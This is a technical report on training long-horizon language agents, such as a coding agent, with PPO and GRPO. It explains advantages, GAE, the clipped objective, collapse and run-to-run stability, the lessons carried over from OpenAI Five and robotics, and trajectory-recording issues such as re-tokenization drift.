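# Training goal-reaching language model agents with PPO, and the problem of stability on long trajectories

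## What PPO is and what a goal-reaching language agent is

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning improves a decision-making program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making high-scoring actions more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became the usual method for tuning language models to human preferences, and developers now use it and its close relatives to train language models that pursue a goal over many steps.

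A goal-reaching language agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that output before writing its next command. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with preference tuning, where the model sees one prompt, writes one response, and receives one score before the episode ends. Formally, preference tuning is a decision problem of length one. An agent makes a long sequence of decisions in an environment that it can only partly observe and that changes as it acts.

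### A coding agent

This report uses a coding agent as its example throughout, modelled on the one trained in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025). Suppose a user reports that a date-parsing library crashes on dates without a time zone. The agent receives the report and a sandboxed copy of the code, and must change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see.

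The model's first output might be two sentences of reasoning and a command that searches for the parsing function. The environment returns the matching lines. The next output opens a file, and the environment returns its contents. The model then makes an edit, runs a short script to reproduce the crash, gets an error message and makes a second edit. Eventually it writes a submit command, which ends the attempt. The hidden tests run, and the attempt passes or fails.

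The *policy* is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An *action*, for now, is one token that the model writes, and the *state* is all the text the model has as input when it writes that token: the bug report, its own earlier outputs and the environment's replies. The environment's real state is larger and, according to Golubev and colleagues, includes the file system, the source code and any running processes, which the model can observe only through the output of its commands. A *turn* is one complete model response followed by one reply from the environment.

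A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt. It includes the environment's replies, but these are not actions, because the policy did not choose them. The *horizon* is the length of a trajectory, in tokens or in turns. Golubev and colleagues trained first with a limit of about 65,000 tokens and then with a limit of about 131,000. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, limited their terminal-using agents to 65,536 tokens and 64 turns.

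The reward in this example is *sparse*. The agent receives a reward only at the end, 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-World* (2026) and *SWE-Master* (2026), which also train coding agents, use the same rule. In *SWE-Master*, about 20% of trajectories ran out of tokens or turns before the submit command and received 0, even when the agent had made partial progress. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. The remedy was to submit and test the code as it stood when the budget ran out, along with some reshaping of the reward.

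### From reward to advantage

PPO builds on a simpler method, the policy gradient. The aim is to adjust the model's weights, θ, so that the expected reward rises. Take N trajectories, write R for the final reward of each, and estimate the direction in which to move the weights as

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} R(\tau_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here π is the policy, and the gradient of log π is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of action a in state s. The update moves the weights in that direction for every token in the trajectory, in proportion to the reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed attempts contribute nothing to the update, and successful attempts push up the probability of every token they contain, including tokens that did not help reach the goal.

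This direction is right on average, but any single estimate of it is very noisy, because one number at the end is used to score thousands of tokens. Wei and colleagues prove that, when the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the per-token gradients have bounded average size, the variance of a one-trajectory estimate is at most proportional to the horizon. This is only an upper bound, but in small control tasks they also measured more noise relative to the gradient at longer horizons.

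Subtracting a *baseline* from the reward reduces the noise. A baseline b(s) is any number that depends on the state but not on the action taken there, and subtracting it leaves the average direction unchanged. To see why, average the gradient of log π over all the actions the policy might take in a state:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

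Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. It does change how widely individual gradient estimates scatter around that average. If the coding agent fixes the time-zone bug in one attempt out of four, a baseline of 0.25 changes the reward for a success from 1 to 0.75 and the reward for a failure from 0 to −0.25, so failures also contribute to the update.

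The natural baseline is the expected final reward from the current state, written V(s). The *advantage* of an action is the expected reward after taking that action, minus V(s). It measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average from the same state. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting each action by its advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. The true advantage is unknown, so the training software has to estimate it.

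### The critic and GAE

PPO uses a *critic*, a second model that reads the trajectory up to some point and predicts the final reward. For language models, the critic is typically about as large as the policy. Training minimizes the squared error between the critic's prediction and a target, which in the simplest case is the reward the attempt received.

With a critic in hand, the software can score an action before the attempt is over, by checking whether the prediction went up or down. This difference is the temporal-difference term:

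$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The reward r is 0 at every step but the last, and V is 0 once the attempt has ended. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less; the example below sets it to 1. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up the present and later temporal-difference terms with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

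The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the weights shrink. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the advantage depends on two neighbouring predictions of the critic. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the reward actually received minus V(s). A lower λ means more *bootstrapping*, which is using the critic's later predictions in place of the reward.

Suppose the coding agent succeeds in four steps, with the invented critic predictions below. (Each step stands for a whole turn here, to keep the table short.)

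| Step | Critic's prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searches for the parser | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Opens the right file | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Makes a clumsy edit | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Repairs the edit and submits | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The clumsy edit gets an advantage of 0.40 at λ = 1 only because a success came later. Its advantage of −0.05 at λ = 0 is a better estimate if the critic is right. At λ = 0, however, any error in the critic passes directly into the policy, while at λ = 1 the estimate is correct on average however bad the critic is. The 2015 paper treats this bias as a worse problem than noise, because more samples average out noise, but training with a biased estimate can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. With λ fixed below 1, the weight on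 the real outcome shrinks with each step between an action and the end, so the advantages of early actions depend more on the critic's predictions in longer trajectories.

### The importance ratio and the clip

Trajectories take a lot of computation to produce, since each one may involve dozens of model outputs and program runs. To avoid wasting them, PPO takes several small gradient steps on each batch instead of discarding it after one. A fixed copy of the policy generates a batch of trajectories, the software computes the advantages, and the optimizer makes a number of passes over that batch before the updated policy generates the next one.

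After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. The *importance ratio* measures how far it has moved on each token:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

If a token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it and has 0.14 now, the ratio is 1.4. Multiplying the advantage by the ratio gives an objective that matches the policy gradient at the start, when every ratio is 1. Maximizing it without any limit leads to excessively large updates, because the optimizer can keep raising the score of a good token by making it ever more likely. PPO's clipped objective removes that incentive:

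$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t\hat A_t\right)\right],\qquad \bar\rho_t=\max\left(1-\epsilon,\ \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\epsilon)\right)$$

Here ρ̄ is the ratio clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, so values outside the range are replaced by the nearest endpoint. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

If the token with ratio 1.4 has an advantage of +1, the unclipped term is 1.4 and the clipped term is 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, which does not change when the ratio moves slightly, so this token contributes no gradient.

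Now suppose the advantage is −1. The unclipped term is −1.4, the clipped term is −1.2, and the minimum is −1.4. The clip has no effect. At a ratio of 10 the term would be −10, and there is no floor. The same calculation for a ratio of 0.6 completes the picture:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient from this token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
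| −1 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.4 | present, and grows with the ratio without limit |
| +1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | present, but bounded |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

This asymmetry is deliberate, because Schulman and colleagues wanted the PPO objective to be pessimistic. It leaves out a change in the ratio when the change would improve the objective, and includes it when the change would make the objective worse. If a bad token has become more likely, the gradient pushes its probability back down. That direction is sensible, but the gradient scales with the ratio, so a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate an update.

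One known fix is "dual-clip" PPO, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) used to train an agent for the game Honor of Kings in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When a token's advantage is negative, dual-clip PPO stops that token's term in the objective from falling below a constant c times the advantage. With c = 3 and an advantage of −1, the term never falls below −3, and a token whose ratio exceeds 3 contributes no gradient.

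It is also easy to read too much into the word "clip". Clipping does not hold the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. It only stops a token from pushing its own ratio further out, and updates on other tokens change the same weights and can carry it there anyway. (How well a token-by-token limit works on long, stale trajectories is a separate matter.)

The original evidence for clipping is strong but comes from a setting very different from language agents. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. Removing clipping gave −0.39, worse than random, though the average was negative only because of one task.

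### GRPO: the same clip with a different baseline

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it for mathematics problems, gives two reasons. A critic of comparable size to the policy costs a lot of memory and computation, and a reward that arrives only on the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of G attempts at the same task and uses their average reward as the baseline:

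$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

where R̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Every token that the model wrote in attempt i receives the same advantage.

Suppose the coding agent tries the time-zone bug four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Software that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5.) A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it uses +0.75 and −0.25. If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

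GRPO gives the clumsy edit and the repair the same advantage, +1.73, because both are in the successful attempt, while a good search command in a failed attempt gets −0.58. These errors average out over many groups, as they do in the plain policy gradient, but each update is coarse. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, point out that the unbounded case in the clipping table is therefore more dangerous for GRPO than for PPO, since useful tokens regularly get a negative advantage. They capped the ratio at 1.2 for negative advantages and added a floor for positive ones. With these changes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 20.7% accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems, compared with 17.5% for ordinary GRPO. The model answered each problem in a single response, without interacting with an environment.

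GRPO counts as a PPO-style method because it shares PPO's importance ratio and clipping. In the objectives Golubev and colleagues give for a multi-turn agent, the two methods differ mainly in the advantage. PPO uses a critic-based estimate for each token, while GRPO uses one group-relative value for the whole trajectory. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also calls GRPO a PPO-inspired algorithm with a very similar loss and no learned value function.

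In practice, the names "PPO" and "GRPO" have come to refer mostly to the choice of baseline. Wei and colleagues compare the two under a shared objective that, instead of clipping, discards tokens whose ratio falls outside the range 0.5 to 5. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of attempts, so the ratio should still have been 1 when the gradient was computed, and clipping should have had essentially no effect. That run also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, roughly a hundredth of what coding agents now use, so it may not show that critics are unnecessary for such agents.

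### What counts as a stable run

*ARLArena* (2026), a study of training recipes for agents, describes this kind of training as "highly unstable and prone to collapse". *Collapse* here means a sharp, lasting fall in performance or in the variety of the agent's behaviour. The definition includes variety because the score can stay steady while the behaviour degrades. *RAGEN-2* (2026) documents agents whose reasoning looks varied on any one task but no longer depends on which task it is. A *stable run* completes its planned updates without collapse, and does so again when the team repeats it.

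Both conditions, the full length and the repetition, come from experience with failed training runs. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) gives the clearest numbers. It trained the search agent Search-R1 ten times and counted a run as collapsed when its score dropped to near zero and did not recover. One of the ten runs had collapsed after 200 steps, seven after 500, and nine after 1,000. A team that trained this agent once and stopped at step 200 would most likely have seen no collapse and called the method stable. Search-R1 was the baseline for the paper's own method, which had no collapses in ten runs, so the comparison between the two deserves some caution. That concern applies less to the rise in Search-R1's collapses as training went on.

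A few repeated runs are weak evidence that a method is stable. If a method collapses in 30% of runs, three runs will all survive about a third of the time. Even if ten out of ten runs survive, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The problem is older than language agents. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that random variation between runs makes results on simulated robots hard to interpret. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) retells their most striking case: ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings, split into two groups of five, can produce average learning curves that look like two different algorithms. (The random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, was the only difference.)

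Language model training can be less erratic than this. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated its code-writing runs with three seeds, and the final scores had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point or less at 32 billion parameters and roughly 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. But those runs involved pure reasoning without multi-turn interaction, so they don't show how stable training would be on trajectories of a hundred turns.

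Researchers repeat training runs least often where repetition would be most informative. Wei and colleagues used five seeds for their small control tasks, three for single-turn mathematics and one for the long-horizon terminal agents, presumably because of the cost. Publication filters the evidence further. Verma (2026) describes the published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked" in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs.

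Error bars can leave out the variation between training runs. Golubev and colleagues report that their final coding agent solves 39.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The error comes from evaluating one trained model ten times. It measures how precisely they know that model's score, but not whether a second training run would reach 39% or collapse.

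## How PPO came from games and robots to language agents

PPO began as a simpler replacement for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which caps how far each update may move the policy. TRPO measures this movement with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and enforcing the cap requires a compute-heavy second-order calculation. Schulman and colleagues wanted the same reliability from ordinary gradient steps, so they used clipping. They also tried adding a KL divergence penalty to the objective instead. On their seven robotics tasks, the best penalty had an average score of 0.74, compared with 0.82 for the best clipping range.

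PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training in 30 of 49 Atari games, a measure that favors fast learning. Over the last 100 episodes, however, ACER, an older and more complicated method, led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO's simplicity probably helped it spread. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn from data the current policy has just generated.

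These benchmarks are weak evidence about long horizons. PPO can run the policy for a fixed number of steps, far fewer than a full episode, and use the critic's prediction for the state where it stops in place of all later rewards. Discounting further reduces the influence of distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a usual value for the robotics tasks, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%.

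### OpenAI Five

The video game Dota 2 was a much harder test. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that learned the game with PPO by playing against itself. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so a game lasted about 20,000 steps. Its policy was a recurrent network with 159 million parameters. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, if games that the human players abandoned are counted as wins.

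Berner and colleagues express the discount factor γ as a look-ahead in game time:

$$H=\frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

T is the length of one step, 0.133 seconds, and a reward H seconds away keeps about 37% of its value. H measures discounting and is separate from the horizon. Over ten months of training, they raised H from 60 seconds to 840, or from about 450 steps to 6,300. With H at 60 seconds, a victory 45 minutes away has practically no weight at the start of the game, while at 840 seconds it keeps about 4% of its value. They also took a skilled agent trained with H at 180 seconds and continued its training with higher values of H. Its win rate against the starting version kept rising up to the highest values they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though with diminishing returns.

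But the agent received rewards throughout the game, so the critic could learn from more than the final result. A win was worth 5 points, and the team added many smaller rewards and penalties, such as 2.25 to 4.5 points for destroying a tower, −1 for a hero's death and 0.006 for each unit of gold.

OpenAI Five depended heavily on that critic. It used GAE with λ = 0.95, which puts most of the weight on the next 20 steps, less than three seconds of play. The game machines also sent their data in segments of 256 steps, or about 34 seconds. If a decision led to a reward ten minutes later, that reward could reinforce the decision only through the critic's predictions. So the result is good evidence that a critic can help assign credit across thousands of steps, at least when frequent rewards help to keep it accurate.

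One small experiment came closer to the sparse reward of a coding agent. Berner and colleagues kept only the reward for winning or losing and raised H to one hour. The agent learned much more slowly, but it reached 155 on a skill scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written bot scores about 100. (The version that beat the world champions scored 254, and a gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of games.)

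I would expect a coding agent to have a harder time than this, because self-play makes a win-or-loss reward unusually informative.

When two equal copies of a game-playing agent play each other, one wins, so about half of the recorded attempts are successes. But a coding agent may fail at a hard bug every time, and when every attempt gets a reward of 0, there is no way to tell from the rewards which actions were better.

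OpenAI Five's training does not meet the definition of a stable run, because the team changed the game version, the network or its inputs about twenty times, tried settings and reverted them, and restarted from earlier points. A second run, called Rerun, is better evidence of stability. It trained from scratch in the final environment for two months, with planned changes to only four settings, and eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

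### Fresh data, used once

One of PPO's original attractions was that it could take several passes over each batch. OpenAI Five ended up using each sample about once.

One pool of machines played the games and another computed the updates. At first, the game machines sent data only after finishing a whole game. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of gradient steps old, and Berner and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were "often useless or destructive". Sending the data in short segments during the game fixed most of the problem.

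They then measured how much stale data hurt learning by adding delays on purpose. The optimizer published a new version of the policy every 32 gradient steps, and they defined staleness as the number of versions between the policy that generated the data and the policy in training. A staleness of about 8 slowed learning significantly, even though that is only a few minutes in a run of many months. Reusing each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. With about six uses per sample, the agent stalled below 75 on the skill scale, worse than the hand-written bot.

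Using only fresh data can also slow training. A synchronous version, with no stale or reused data, learned about as much per update as the normal setup but took nearly three times as much wall-clock time to reach a score of 150.

These experiments covered roughly the first week of training, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, with one run for most settings. Four repeats of the baseline differed by only about 2 points, so the large effects are probably real. The team increased reuse by running fewer games at once, which also made the data less varied, so the reuse result mixes the effects of both changes.

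Raising the batch size from 123,000 steps to 983,000 also made early learning about 2.5 times faster, but used eight times the computation. The largest batches held 2.9 million steps, split into about 184,000 excerpts of 16 steps. That is only about 150 games' worth of play, but the excerpts came from many games in progress, so they were less alike than neighbouring steps of one game.

A team training a coding agent has less room to follow this recipe. An unfinished Dota game already contains rewards, while an unfinished bug fix contains none, so the training software usually waits for the attempt to end. (Newer methods try to correct for stale data instead of avoiding it.)

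### The robot hand

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used the same training system, unmodified, to teach a simulated robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. The policy acted about 12 times a second. Each action earned a reward equal to the decrease in the angle between the block's orientation and the target, plus 5 points for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block. The critic also received measurements that the policy did not, such as the block's velocity, and these may have made its predictions easier to learn.

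The simulator randomly varied friction, mass and other properties so that the policy would also work on a physical hand. Training took about 100 years of simulated experience, which 6,144 processor cores generated in 50 hours. In the median trial, the trained policy made 50 successful rotations in a row in simulation, the most the test allowed, and 13 on the physical hand.

Andrychowicz and colleagues report "almost no instability in training", although their training curves show one seed per experiment. PPO had nearly ideal conditions, with a reward on every action and a century of easily collected experience, so their result is weak evidence that it would be stable with sparse rewards and trajectories that are hard to collect.

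### How much of the credit belongs to clipping

None of these successes reveals which part of PPO was responsible. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined the standard PPO code and listed nine additions that the 2017 paper barely described or left out. Examples are rescaling the rewards, normalizing the observations, lowering the learning rate during training and starting the network from specially scaled weights. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such additions on three simulated robots, using at least 80 agents for each average:

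| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The additions mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, as measured by the largest difference on each task. With the additions, TRPO clearly beat PPO on Humanoid.

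The bottom row seems to contradict Schulman and colleagues, whose scores dropped sharply without clipping. Tuning probably explains much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues removed the clip and kept most other settings fixed, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings, including the best combination of additions. Their chosen learning rates were five to eight times smaller than those for ordinary PPO, and smaller steps can partly substitute for clipping.

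They also found that the largest importance ratios during training consistently exceeded the clipping limit. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of a batch, so the learning rate and the optimizer determine the size of that step.

Several of the additions don't carry over directly to language agents. Text has no numerical observations to normalize, and a pretrained model already has its weights. PPO for language agents is therefore a somewhat different algorithm from the PPO that worked on robots. Comparisons between named methods, including the 2026 comparison of PPO and GRPO on control tasks, can depend on details that the names don't specify.

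### The first language agents

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first uses of PPO to train a language model as an agent. The method, GLAM, trained Flan-T5, a pretrained model with 780 million parameters, in a text version of BabyAI. BabyAI is a grid world in which the agent carries out instructions such as putting one object next to another. The agent had six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and received a reward only when it completed the task. The reward was larger if it finished sooner.

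At each step, the software computed the probability that the model would write each of the six commands, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and sampled one command. PPO treated the whole command as one action. A small network on top of the language model was the critic.

Across four seeds, the agent's average success rate reached 80% after 250,000 steps. After 1.5 million steps, a version that kept only the pretrained word embeddings was still below 20%, and a conventional PPO agent, which received the grid as symbols instead of text, had almost reached 40%. Pretraining evidently made it much easier to find the sparse reward. But the horizon was short. Each task took place in a single room of 8 by 8 tiles, and the model's input held only the last three observations and two actions, so it did not grow with the trajectory.

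Scoring commands this way favors short ones, regardless of how sensible they are, because a command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has probability 0.5, a two-token command gets 0.25 and a five-token command gets 0.03. In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by dividing each command's log-probability by its number of words. Their method, TWOSOME, kept the 7 billion parameters of LLaMA-7B fixed and trained 4.2 million added weights. The agent had two cooking tasks in the game Overcooked, with some intermediate rewards and a limit of 200 time steps, and two household tasks in the simulator VirtualHome, with a reward only at the end.

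With the correction, the agent succeeded in 100% of test episodes on all four tasks, with three seeds each. Without it, the average success rate on two tasks was 67% with a standard deviation of 47 points, consistent with two perfect runs and one complete failure. The uncorrected agents often learned quickly before their performance dropped suddenly. This is an early example of a language agent collapsing because of how the software turned token probabilities into action probabilities.

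Tan and colleagues also found training unstable when they updated the policy several times on the same data, so they used each sample only once. They switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it changes the model's probabilities even when the weights stay the same.

Both methods have to score every permitted command at every step, which is practical with six commands but impossible with the open-ended commands of a coding agent. The horizons were also much shorter than today's. At about five tokens per command, a full 200-step cooking episode contains at most about 1,000 action tokens, while Golubev and colleagues allowed their coding agent trajectories of about 131,000 tokens.

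In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to models that take images as well as text. They used the task reward to train the whole model, and their 7-billion-parameter agents outperformed the commercial models GPT4-V and Gemini on multi-step tasks. Their agents were specialists and the commercial models were general-purpose, so the result is better evidence that the training worked than that the smaller model was more capable overall.

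*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses a hierarchical method designed for interactions of many turns. A critic learns the value of whole turns, and a second level uses those values to train the choice of tokens within each turn. The critic then has to propagate credit across turns, which are far fewer than tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested the method online, with the agent collecting its own data, and developed an offline variant for data collected in advance.

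### What carries over and what changes

The clipped objective, the critic and GAE carried over to language agents with little change, as did the division between machines that act and machines that train. The conditions around them changed a great deal:

| What changes | Games and robots | Long-horizon language agents | PPO assumption under strain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | Random weights | A capable pretrained model | Policy and critic improve together from nothing |
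| Action set | A few joint movements, or up to 80,000 game actions | The whole vocabulary, at every token | The importance ratio is a good measure of how far the policy has moved |
| Size of a decision | One action | Up to thousands of tokens | One step is a meaningful unit for discounting and GAE |
| Reward | Frequent, hand-designed | Often one number at the end | The critic gets regular feedback |
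| Trajectories | Cheap and plentiful | Few and costly | Large, fresh batches average out the noise |
| Software | Small networks that are cheap to run | Separate programs for generation and training | The recorded probabilities match those that the training software computes |

GLAM's results show that a pretrained policy is a large advantage, but it is competent from the first step, while the critic's output layer often starts out random. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the critic a higher learning rate. A bad critic can damage abilities that a pretrained policy already has, whereas it can do little harm to a random one.

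OpenAI Five already had 8,000 to 80,000 actions available at an average step, so large action sets were not new. The difficulty with language models is that many tokens are very unlikely, and the ratio exaggerates small changes in their probability. If a token goes from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the ratio is 2, far outside the usual clipping range, though the policy behaves almost as before. A token that goes from 0.50 to 0.59 has a ratio of only 1.18, so the clip has no effect on this much larger change in probability.

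The settings from games also have different effects when each step is a token. With λ = 0.95, the 20 steps that get most of the weight in GAE cover about one sentence of text. A discount factor of 0.9993, which gave OpenAI Five a look-ahead of about three minutes, would shrink a reward at the end of 65,536 tokens to almost nothing at the first token. Setting the discount factor to 1 avoids this, but leaves only λ and the critic to reduce noise.

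When one program generates text quickly and another computes gradients, the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with the same weights. If the training program divides its own probability by the one the generation program recorded, the ratio may differ from 1 before the first update, and PPO will treat the difference as a change in the policy.

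## Building the environment and recording long trajectories correctly

PPO needs an exact record of which tokens the policy wrote, how probable each one was, and whether the attempt succeeded. Keeping that record is easy when the training program also runs the simulator. But a coding agent often works inside a *harness*, a separate program such as Claude Code or OpenHands that builds each prompt, runs the model's commands and manages the history. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training software then receives only a series of requests and responses, and has to reconstruct the trajectory from them.

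### From a trajectory to training data

For the agent with the time-zone bug, the harness sends the bug report and instructions as text. A *chat template* adds markers that show where each message begins and ends, and a tokenizer converts the result into token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary. The generation software samples a response one token at a time and stores each token's ID and log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave the token.

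The harness runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the history, turn after turn. When the attempt ends, the training software attaches the reward to the last token that the model wrote:

| Part of the trajectory | Source | Mask | Stored log-probabilities | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions and bug report | Harness | 0 | none | 0 |
| Reasoning and a search command | Policy | 1 | one per token | 0 |
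| Matching lines of code | Environment | 0 | none | 0 |
| An edit and a test script | Policy | 1 | one per token | 0 |
| Error message | Environment | 0 | none | 0 |
| Second edit and submit command | Policy | 1 | one per token | 1, on the last token |

The mask, m, is 1 for tokens that the policy chose and 0 for everything else. PPO's clipped objective then becomes an average over the policy's own tokens:

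$$J(\theta)=\frac{\sum_j m_j\,\min\left(\rho_j\hat A_j,\ \bar\rho_j\hat A_j\right)}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Tokens with a mask of 0 stay in the model's input, so they still affect the probabilities of later tokens, but they have no term in the objective. Without the mask, a successful attempt would make the policy more likely to write the sandbox's error messages itself. *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's technical report on an open-weight model, and *Polar* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA training system, both apply this rule.

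The log-probabilities supply the denominator of the importance ratio. GLM-5's developers use the stored values directly because the weights may change several times during one long attempt, and recomputing the old probabilities would mean keeping every intermediate version of the model. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a terminal-using agent with PPO, recomputes the values with the training software instead.

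### Re-tokenization drift

Many harnesses exchange text with the model, which can cause *re-tokenization drift* because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. In an example from He and colleagues, the model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". When the harness sends the history back for the next turn, the tokenizer splits the word into "hav" and "ing". If the training software works from the second version, it adjusts the probability of tokens that the policy never sampled. It also computes the probability of every later token from a slightly different history.

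He and colleagues observed two other causes. A chat template may format a whole conversation differently from its separate messages. Qwen's template, for example, can drop the marker that opened an earlier stretch of reasoning. Software that reads the model's tool calls may also change their spacing or repair invalid syntax before passing them on, which changes the text as well as the tokens.

In *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT team found drift in about 40% of samples on tasks of around 200 turns. Even a rare error can affect many long trajectories because it can occur at any turn. If every turn has the same independent chance of drift, a chance of one in 400 is enough to affect about 40% of 200-turn trajectories.

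Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, converted single-turn answers from four models to text and tokenized them again. The tokens changed in up to 5.2% of the smallest model's answers and in less than 0.4% of the other three models' answers. At most 0.08% of all tokens changed in any setting.

They also measured how sensitive training is to such changes by deliberately splitting tokens in two. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the weight update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with different attempts did. Splitting an early token moved it 1.65 times as far as splitting a late one. These shifts were partly in the same direction across batches, so larger batches would not average them out completely.

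However, one token in 25 is about 50 times the highest rate in their audit, and even larger changes had no clear effect on the final result. Dong and Qin trained pairs of models on a fixed set of answers, with a tenth of the tokens split for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

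I doubt that a few re-split words are enough to make a run collapse. But this audit covers only changes that leave the text intact, and agents are also exposed to changes in the text itself. Dong and Qin also constructed nine examples in which software rewrote a tool call, and the text changed in all nine.

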